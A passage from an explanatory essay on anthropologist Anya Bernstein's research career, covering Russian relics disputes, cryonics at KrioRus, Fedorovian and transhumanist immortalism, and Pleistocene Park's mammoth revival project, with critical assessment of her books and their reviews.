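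Bernstein argues that both secular law and religious thought run into contradictions here, and that the state could not win by ordinary judicial means without overriding the law. In the process, the argument stopped being about the relics themselves, which became a kind of "black box" whose contents nobody could name or classify. She thinks politics itself takes shape in such disputes over the limits of the sacred and who sets them.

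This was good preparation for KrioRus, which also looks after bodies that are hard to classify. A court would presumably consider them corpses, but the relatives who pay for their storage hope to see them alive again.

### How the immortalists took over the project

In July 2014 Bernstein began a four-year project with $183,831 from the US National Science Foundation. Its abstract, on the grants database Grantome, covers religion and politics in Russia, including the recent "blasphemy" trials, but does not mention immortality. She proposed to find out why certain symbols have an emotional force that drives people to political action. She had asked much the same question about dead bodies in the relics article. She also challenged the common view that religion was simply returning around the world, and that in former socialist countries it was coming back after years of repression.

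By 2017 the immortalists had become her main subject. That year the American Council of Learned Societies gave her a fellowship for *The Future of Immortality*. In the earlier abstract she had promised to expand "current Euro-American understandings" of secularism, and in the new one she promised the same for the relationship between science and religion. The repetition probably reflects a real continuity between the projects, although academics do reuse their grant prose.

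Her first journal article on the immortalists is further evidence of this. *Freeze, die, come to life* (Bernstein, 2015) is about disputes over religion among Russian transhumanists and their conflict with the Orthodox Church. She traces these disputes to different assumptions about what a human being is. The article could almost be a fourth study of the border between the religious and the secular, though it deals with frozen bodies instead of icons and relics.

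The route from lamas to immortalists seems to have been less direct than it sounds in the interview. Bernstein came across Fedorov's name through her research on Itigelov, but her work on Orthodoxy gave her a question to bring to Fedorov's followers. That work also made her better suited to study them, because a specialist in Siberian Buddhism would not necessarily know much about how Russian atheists and Orthodox believers argue.

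Kuchinov proposed a different connection. *The Future of Immortality* opens with a demonstration for immortality in Moscow in autumn 2012, which united people of very different views. People of equally different views had also united to condemn the members of Pussy Riot, whom a court had recently sentenced. Kuchinov wondered whether both kinds of unity came from the "so-called Russian soul". Bernstein doubted this because she considers immortalism a more existential matter.

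Bernstein mentioned that Anastasia Gacheva, who runs the Fedorov Museum-Library in Moscow, links the two subjects. Gacheva thinks somebody is setting science and religion against each other in Russia, and she sees the Pussy Riot affair the same way. This makes sense for a Fedorovian, since the Common Cause depends on scientists and believers working together.

In 2017 Bernstein came back to the man who had started all this. Bernstein and Yurchak, in *Sacred necropolitics*, discuss an essay of Yurchak's about Lenin and the end of the Soviet Union. Yurchak (2017), in *The canon and the mushroom*, argues that the Communist Party tried to revive its ideology around 1990 by returning to Lenin's original words, and achieved the opposite. Everything the Party said had drawn its legitimacy from Lenin, so once people could argue about what he had really meant, nothing remained to settle the argument.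 (The mushroom comes from a television hoax of 1991, in which the musician Sergey Kuryokhin explained to viewers that Lenin had been one.)

The conversation covers blasphemy as well as resurrection and immortality, and its title reuses "necropolitics", Bernstein's word for the political use of Itigelov. Lenin is relevant to all of these subjects. His government had opened the tombs of saints to show believers that the bodies inside had rotted, and a few years later it went to great trouble to keep his own body from rotting.

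### Do the body, time, life and death connect it all?

Bernstein links her projects through the themes of the body, time, life and death. In Buryatia, for example, different periods of time overlap in the ruins of temples, and lamas travel through time by being reborn. Transhumanists want to free themselves from time altogether. She also points out that doctors, like lamas, keep revising where life ends. Brain death became an accepted criterion only in the 1970s, and she calls it a "convenient fiction", a description she thinks fits all social practices.

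This is true but does not explain much, because most studies of religion involve bodies, time and death somewhere. It also fits some of her work better than the rest, since the article on shamanic tourism is mainly about land and who can claim it, and the one on the art wars is mainly about images. She had been asked what connected her very mixed subjects, and almost anyone can find a common theme in their own career if asked.

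A narrower version of this explanation holds up better. Itigelov, Lenin, the saints in the relics case and the people in KrioRus's tanks are all dead bodies that somebody refuses to treat as merely dead. In each case, people argue over what the body is and who has the right to decide. Bernstein first came across that argument among Buddhists, and she was unusually well prepared to study it.

The comparison is weaker for reincarnation, which even Bernstein counts as immortality only metaphorically. Buddhism teaches that everyone is reborn, whether they want to be or not, that the eventual aim is to escape the cycle, and that no permanent self passes from one life to the next. Most transhumanists want one particular person to carry on, preferably with his or her memories. Khentrul Rinpoche felt nothing special until he saw his predecessor's photograph. Buddhists could still accept him as a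 successful return, but a cryonics customer who woke up with so little sense of a previous life would have reason to consider the procedure a failure.

### Where did the Buddhists go?

Kuchinov told Bernstein, who had spent a decade studying Buddhists and shamans, that *The Future of Immortality* had come across as a rather "Christian" book. The immortalisms it describes all seemed to have Christianity in common, together with atheism as its "secular twin brother". Buddhism appears only briefly, through Dmitry Itskov, a media entrepreneur who wants to move human minds into artificial bodies. Kuchinov also found shamanism missing, having read a paper on shamanic immortalism among the Udmurts, a people of the Volga region, in a collection from a 1990s conference.

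Bernstein replied that she had limited the book to technological and scientific immortalism, which excluded the shamans in any case. In Russia, this kind of immortalism grew mostly out of a modernised Christianity, above all Fedorov's. Her account of Fedorov is well supported. Kirill Chepurin and Alex Dubilet describe him as an "unorthodox Russian Orthodox thinker" who turned resurrection from something people believe in or hope for into a duty the living must carry out for the dead.

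She also named some exceptions. The rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, another ancestor of Russian immortalism, owed more to theosophy, an occult movement that borrowed heavily from Buddhism and Hinduism. Among living Russians, Pavel Luksha and Timur Shchukin draw on eastern traditions. They promote a "NeuroNet" in which human minds could merge, and they care more about the survival of humanity than of any one person. Bernstein included them partly because they are not, strictly speaking, immortalists.

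The transhumanists rejected the NeuroNet. Bernstein finds this "very Christian", even though they are atheists, because they assume that the eternal life of a unique person is what matters. This is her most interesting argument for a Christian inheritance, but also her least secure. Christianity may well have shaped how Russian atheists think about the person, but people who are afraid of dying don't need a religious reason to reject a future in which they would no longer exist as themselves.

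## What did she find among the immortalists, and what has she studied since?

Bernstein went to Moscow with a theory of cryonics from an article she had read for her course on death, which treated it as an expression of American libertarian capitalism. On this view, people sign up because they want complete control over their own time and bodies, and they talk about cryonics as an investment in themselves or a kind of life insurance. Most of them are white men in technical jobs. Bernstein told Kuchinov that the theory had seemed convincing.

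By her own account, Bernstein spent about a year and a half doing fieldwork with Russian transhumanists and decided that the theory was "not entirely correct". The cryonicists she met said that preserving bodies would ideally be a state programme open to everyone, like medical insurance. They ran a company because conditions were less than ideal, and they thought that ethically they should perhaps be doing something else. "No one in America says that," she told Kuchinov. She heard people talk about kinship and care instead of investment and insurance, since the first thing they did was freeze their relatives and even their pets.

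### Mothers, cats and a chinchilla

The history of KrioRus supports her. According to *The Strange and Often Radical Pursuit of Immortality in Russia*, The Nation's review of her second book, the physicist Valerija Pride founded the company in 2006 with an economist and a biophysicist. They mainly wanted to offer free or cheap cryonics to activists' relatives and pets. Pride froze her own mother in 2008. By the time of the review, KrioRus was storing 71 people from 15 countries, 19 cats, 10 dogs, a few smaller animals and a chinchilla. They were kept in two large insulated vats on a volunteer's country plot, an hour outside Moscow.

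Customers arrange in advance for KrioRus to take charge of their bodies at death. Staff replace the blood with a protective fluid and cool the body to −196°C. Preserving only the brain costs about a third as much, and the family can then bury the body with no visible sign that the brain is missing, which avoids quarrels with relatives and priests. Cryonicists also regard this option as "more advanced ideologically", because it implies that a person consists entirely of long-term memories stored in the brain.

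The Nation's reviewer calls Bernstein's contrast with the United States "somewhat shaky". American cryonicists have also concentrated on preserving relatives, especially parents, and anyone who agrees to be frozen has to trust future generations. This is a good objection to a claim about what people do, but a weaker one to a claim about how they justify it. An American company may well preserve its founders' parents without anyone there apologising for its being a company.

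Russians may also have a practical reason for not describing cryonics as insurance. The University of Bergen's *Technoscientific Immortality*, which describes a research project that Bernstein later joined, notes that Americans pay for cryonics largely through insurance products that are less common elsewhere. If Russians can't easily do the same, they have less reason to talk in those terms, whatever they believe about the self. Bernstein's book mentions American cryonics only in passing, so it can't show whether this explanation is right.

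The transhumanists' politics also changed while she was studying them. Few in the Russian movement were libertarians, but during her fieldwork she heard nothing concrete about what kind of society people wanted instead. Then in 2017, when she was back in the United States and following their debates on Facebook, some of them began loudly saying that immortality was impossible under capitalism. The most insistent was Alexey Turchin, a futurist who runs a project called Digital Immortality Now. He and others argued that drug companies competing to sell immortality would end up chasing grants and laundering money.

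Mikhail Batin, a businessman who founded a foundation for life-extension research, changed even more. He had once told Bernstein that the movement needed biology and had no use for the social sciences or humanities. Later he defined transhumanism as a search for forms of cooperation, which she heard as Fedorov's language. She may be right, but people who have spent years trying to fund research on ageing could also come to value cooperation without Fedorov's influence.

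### Who comes back, and as what?

Bernstein's other main finding is that Russian immortalists disagree deeply, so she speaks of several immortalisms. In "Freeze, Die, Come to Life", she calls the human being a "profoundly plastic project", which Russians have reshaped from the esoteric movements before the revolution through the Soviet period to the present. Different ideas of what a human being is lead to different ideas of what it would mean to save one.

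The immortalists differ most obviously over God. Bernstein calls Danila Medvedev, a founder of the Russian Transhumanist Movement and chair of KrioRus's board, an "absolute atheist". Pride is a militant atheist. The Fedorovians around Anastasia Gacheva see resurrection as Christian work, but they are not typical believers. In Russian Orthodox tradition the soul leaves the body forty days after death, so many Orthodox find the storage of corpses appalling, and some of KrioRus's neighbours worry about an invasion of zombies.

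They also disagree about the body. Fedorovians expect to regain their bodies in a transfigured form, while cryonicists try to preserve the body, or at least the brain, until someone can repair it. Dmitry Itskov, who calls himself a "modest producer of immortality", founded the 2045 Initiative to do without the biological body. Through its Avatar Project, the initiative planned to digitise minds and put them into artificial bodies that could in principle last for ever.

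The Russians look less distinctive on this question. *Can Anthropology Look to the Future?*, a Public Books review of Bernstein's book and Abou Farman's study of American transhumanists, explains that Farman's subjects think of the mind as data, so the person survives as long as the information does. A Muscovite who pays to preserve only a brain seems to believe much the same thing.

The sharpest dispute is over who should be revived. Gacheva's mother, Svetlana Semenova, had led the revival of Fedorov's ideas in the late Soviet period. When she was dying in 2014, KrioRus offered to freeze her at no charge, and Gacheva declined on her behalf. Semenova did not object to freezing as such, but she did not want to come back with a handful of chosen people while everyone else stayed dead.

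People often asked Semenova whether Hitler would be resurrected too. Fedorovians answer, half in jest according to Bernstein, that he would repent and be transfigured, and so would be a completely different person. This makes universal resurrection easier to accept, but it becomes less clear that the resurrected person is Hitler. The transhumanists' methods, by contrast, aim to return the same person, but only if someone has paid for the storage.

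Despite this, the two camps were constantly in touch. The Fedorovians once spent about fifteen minutes teaching a group of transhumanists, including Medvedev, to pronounce "apocatastasis", the doctrine that everyone will be saved in the end, even the Devil. Bernstein, who was there, says they practised it in chorus. She thinks the groups quarrel and denounce each other but also depend on each other, because they have no one else to talk to.

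The immortalists share an idea of mortals as a political group. Bernstein analyses this with the anthropologist Paul Rabinow's term "biosociality", for communities that form around a shared biological condition, usually a disease. Two early followers of Fedorov, Alexander Gorsky and Nikolai Setnitsky, had already adapted Marx's slogan to "Mortals of all countries, unite!" The transhumanists' favourite model is the AIDS activism of the 1980s, when patients lobbied governments and drug companies and forced the development of new treatments. AIDS activists could fill streets, but the 2012 Moscow rally for immortality drew only a few dozen people. This is probably partly because everyone is mortal, and people organise more readily around a threat that singles them out.

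Bernstein considers the transhumanists' image of the future their weakest point. The Fedorovians at least want something like Christian socialism, but the transhumanists told her that they had to avoid dying first and could think about society later. She sees some logic in this, but also political naivety, because they assume there will still be electricity, servers for their digitised minds and somebody to top up the liquid nitrogen. They assume this even though the Soviet state collapsed within living memory.

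### Crimes of compassion and a garage full of paper

In her article *Love and Resurrection* (2016), Bernstein compares two "crimes of compassion", a mercy killing and what she calls a "mercy resurrection". She argues that in both cases, people acting out of love defy the state's claim to decide who is dead, who may die and what may happen to them afterwards, and that both cases also suggest other ways of caring for the dying and the dead, in a legal grey area between violence and mercy.

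The pairing works well as an account of state power but is less convincing as an account of compassion. A mercy killing ends the life of someone who might have wanted to go on living, whereas it is hard to see how an attempt at resurrection could leave a dead person worse off. A court would therefore have good reason to treat the two differently, even if it did not care about protecting a state monopoly over death.

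*Life, unlimited* (Bernstein, 2019) examines archives. Fedorov thought of the museum as a community in which everyone records their own life and their ancestors' lives, and nobody selects what is worth keeping. Bernstein connects this to transhumanists who wear body cameras to record everything they do, and to the speculative idea of using stored genomic data to bring back the dead. In both cases, people treat a human being as a kind of archive. The immortalists want to escape the "violence of the archive", the loss of whatever an archivist chooses not to keep. The phrase plays on the philosopher Jacques Derrida's *Archive Fever*.

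Her best example is a man who came to the Fedorovians' celebration of their founder's birthday. He said he had lost his apartment to a crooked estate agent, and Gacheva at once began looking for somewhere for him to live. But he wanted her to save the archive in his garage, which was due for demolition. Bernstein, Gacheva and an assistant went to the garage and found it stacked to the ceiling with bags of paper, which the man slept on. The bags held old catalogues from technology exhibitions, and everything in them was on the internet. He told them that the archive was the real embodiment of the Common Cause.

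Gacheva's small museum-library had no room for any of it, but she was afraid of what a refusal would do to him, so she and her assistant said they would think of something. The story is a strong criticism of Fedorov's museum, because a museum that never selects needs unlimited space and patience. Even Gacheva, who has done the most to promote Fedorov's ideas, could not provide both.

### The second book and its readers

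*The Future of Immortality* (Bernstein 2019) places these groups in a history that goes back to the nineteenth century. The book also covers biologists who study ageing and the neurotechnology enthusiasts behind NeuroNet. One of the historical figures is Aleksandr Bogdanov, a Bolshevik and science fiction writer who hoped that people would share their health by exchanging blood. He died after an exchange with a student who had tuberculosis. Bernstein also describes the dismay at nineteenth-century physicists' prediction that the universe would eventually run down. Fedorov's project was meant to save the planet from death as well as the people on it.

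From this history she argues that Russian transhumanism is not an American import. She also thinks that the mostly American researchers who call transhumanism a new apocalyptic religion are "somewhat mistaken", because the Russian material is too nuanced to fit that description. She does not accept that immortalists simply want to preserve the present order for ever. In her experience, most tie their own survival to a radical transformation of human life, though some only want to go on as they are. Her larger ambition was to ask what a supposedly peripheral country can show about a global movement, and so build a theory from the "second world", much as the anthropologists Jean and John Comaroff had built a "theory from the south".

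The book won the 2020 William A. Douglass Prize from the Society for the Anthropology of Europe. The publisher quotes praise from Justine Buck Quijada, who had earlier written about Buryat shamans. Quijada thinks Bernstein's comparison of different viewpoints shows how complex the question of what makes people human is.

The reviewer for Public Books finds the case for home-grown origins compelling, and credits both Bernstein and Farman with not dismissing transhumanism as religion in denial. But the reviewer also notes that Bernstein defines Russian transhumanism against an American "other" without openly saying so, and attributes this partly to her writing more like a historian, with an eye for characters and scenes. That explanation is generous, because leaving the comparison implicit also lets Bernstein avoid defending it, and The Nation's reviewer found the same comparison shaky.

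The Nation's reviewer also points out that Bernstein does not mention how sceptical most scientists are of cryonics. She was studying what people believe, so she did not have to judge whether cryonics would work. But a sentence on this scepticism would have helped, because readers who think revival is possible will see KrioRus's caregiving very differently from those who think it is hopeless.

Bernstein complains that some reviewers presented their own opinions as her arguments. Two of them explained Russian interest in immortality by falling birth rates and high mortality. Another called it a reaction to the "hard" life in Russia, and others linked it to totalitarianism or the environmental crisis. She has a point, since falling birth rates, for instance, can hardly explain Fedorov, who was writing in the nineteenth century.

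She has a weaker case against the reviewer who called Russian immortalism more "spiritual" and "collectivist" than Silicon Valley's. She concedes that the book discusses this difference and objects only to the labels, but Public Books uses almost the same ones. Since she contrasts a language of care with a language of investment, she should probably expect readers to use such labels.

Bernstein's description of immortalism as a marginal movement is now partly out of date. The Moscow Times' *Putin’s Daughter Says Fear of Death Will Drive Advances Against Aging* (2026) reports that Russia is investing in life-extension research and that Putin and his circle take an interest in it, although Bozrova (2026), in *From snake oil to biohacking*, calls Putin's anti-ageing programme "modest".

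### Fedorov in Florida

Bernstein returned to kinship in the Bergen project, which she led with the Norwegian anthropologist Annelin Eriksen on a grant that ran from 2021 to 2024. It was designed to make the comparison her book had left implicit. William Dawley studied American cryonics, especially the community around Alcor in Arizona, the largest such facility in the world, and Bernstein studied KrioRus.

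She also planned to study Fedorov as a theorist of kinship. Fedorov blamed the world's conflicts on an "unkinly" condition in which people have stopped treating each other as relatives. He thought children owe their parents a "resurrectory debt", which each generation would repay by resurrecting the one before it, back to the first humans. This reverses the usual idea that the living owe most to their descendants.

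Bernstein's project includes the Church of Perpetual Life in Florida, which has declared Fedorov a prophet. Every month the church holds a "Remembrance of the Resurrectables" for people in cryonic storage and streams the service on YouTube. According to the University of Bergen, Russian cryonicists regularly send it the names and biographies of their frozen clients. This supports Bernstein's view that Russian ideas can shape a global movement. It also makes the national contrast harder to maintain, since some Americans now talk about cryonics in Fedorov's terms.

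Bernstein's April 2026 CV lists two pieces from this work as forthcoming in the journal *Social Analysis*: her article "To Give Birth to Parents" and an introduction, written with Eriksen, to a special issue on kinship and technological immortality. Another article, on cryonics and kinship across species, was still in progress.

### Mammoths

Her third large project, like her second, began as a footnote. In the conclusion of *The Future of Immortality*, she wrote a footnote of more than half a page about Porfiry Bakhmetyev, a Russian-Bulgarian scientist of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries who studied suspended animation. He thought it might one day bring back extinct animals, such as the mammoths in the permafrost. To bring the note up to date, Bernstein mentioned Stewart Brand, a veteran of the California counterculture who wanted to restore the mammoth, and George Church,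 a Harvard geneticist who was trying to do it by editing genes.

Around the same time, she learned of Pleistocene Park in Arctic Siberia, where the scientist Sergey Zimov and his son Nikita are trying to recreate the grassland that mammoths once grazed. They have brought in bison, musk oxen, yaks and Yakutian horses. Sergey Zimov theorizes that large herbivores can turn wet tundra into steppe, which would slow the thawing of the permafrost and the release of greenhouse gases. Bernstein describes the grass as extra insulation for the frozen ground. The Nation's reviewer adds that steppe should reflect more sunlight and freeze faster in winter.

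In spring 2018 Bernstein was lecturing in California when she heard that Brand and Church were going to visit the park that summer. She contacted them, and in August she went with them and Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*. The temperature was near zero, and they got stuck in mud. The ground had not yet become steppe because the park still had too few animals and no mammoths. Kelly was unperturbed, and said the park was at the stage the Wright brothers had reached shortly before their first flight.

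Since then Bernstein has followed the project from Siberia to Church's laboratory in Boston. Her Harvard profile describes expeditions that carried bison from Europe to the Arctic by truck and barge. Brand and Church expect to produce an elephant with some mammoth genes, which she calls a "mammophant", rather than a pure mammoth. She wants to know what it means for one animal to carry genes from different eras. She lists "Mammoth 2.0", an article about this mixing of eras, as due in the journal *HAU* in autumn 2026.

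Her article on Pleistocene Park, subtitled "Engineering Wilderness in a More-Than-Human World", came out in *Critical Inquiry* in 2024. Bernstein set out the argument in a talk at Princeton in October 2025. She sees the park as a plan for human survival in which the animals are more a means than an end, whereas most projects that return land to the wild put nature first. Yet the park's creators also think of humans, animals and even inorganic matter as collaborators. She traces their outlook partly to the history of Russian science and partly to their experience of the Soviet collapse.

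The second explanation seems at least as promising as the first. Every Russian biologist could draw on a tradition of thinking about mutual aid, but hardly any went to the Arctic to build a steppe, so the Zimovs' own experience may better explain why they did. In *Resurrection is possible not only for people*, an interview about this research, Bernstein and Sivkov (2024) also discuss the park in connection with Russian cosmism, the broader tradition that grew out of Fedorov's ideas.

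This project allows a fairer test of national differences than the study of cryonics, which set a Moscow company beside an article about American ones. Here Bernstein can watch the Russians and Americans work on the same project, dealing with the same mud and the same lack of mammoths. Zimov speaks of saving humanity from catastrophe, while Brand and Church regard the return of lost species as the next step in technical progress. Bernstein finds nothing apocalyptic in Brand and Church's outlook.

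Princeton University Press is due to publish the book, *Pleistocene Park: Extinction and Eternity in the Russian Arctic*, in 2027. Bernstein is writing it for general readers, and an unusual run of fellowships is paying for her time. In 2025 she became a member of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and the American Academy in Berlin's *Current Class of Fellows* lists her as a Berlin Prize holder for spring 2026. She had turned down both institutions before. Harvard University's *Anya Bernstein Awarded 2026 Guggenheim Fellowship* (2026) reports that she was also one of 233 Guggenheim fellows that year, chosen from nearly 5,000 applicants.
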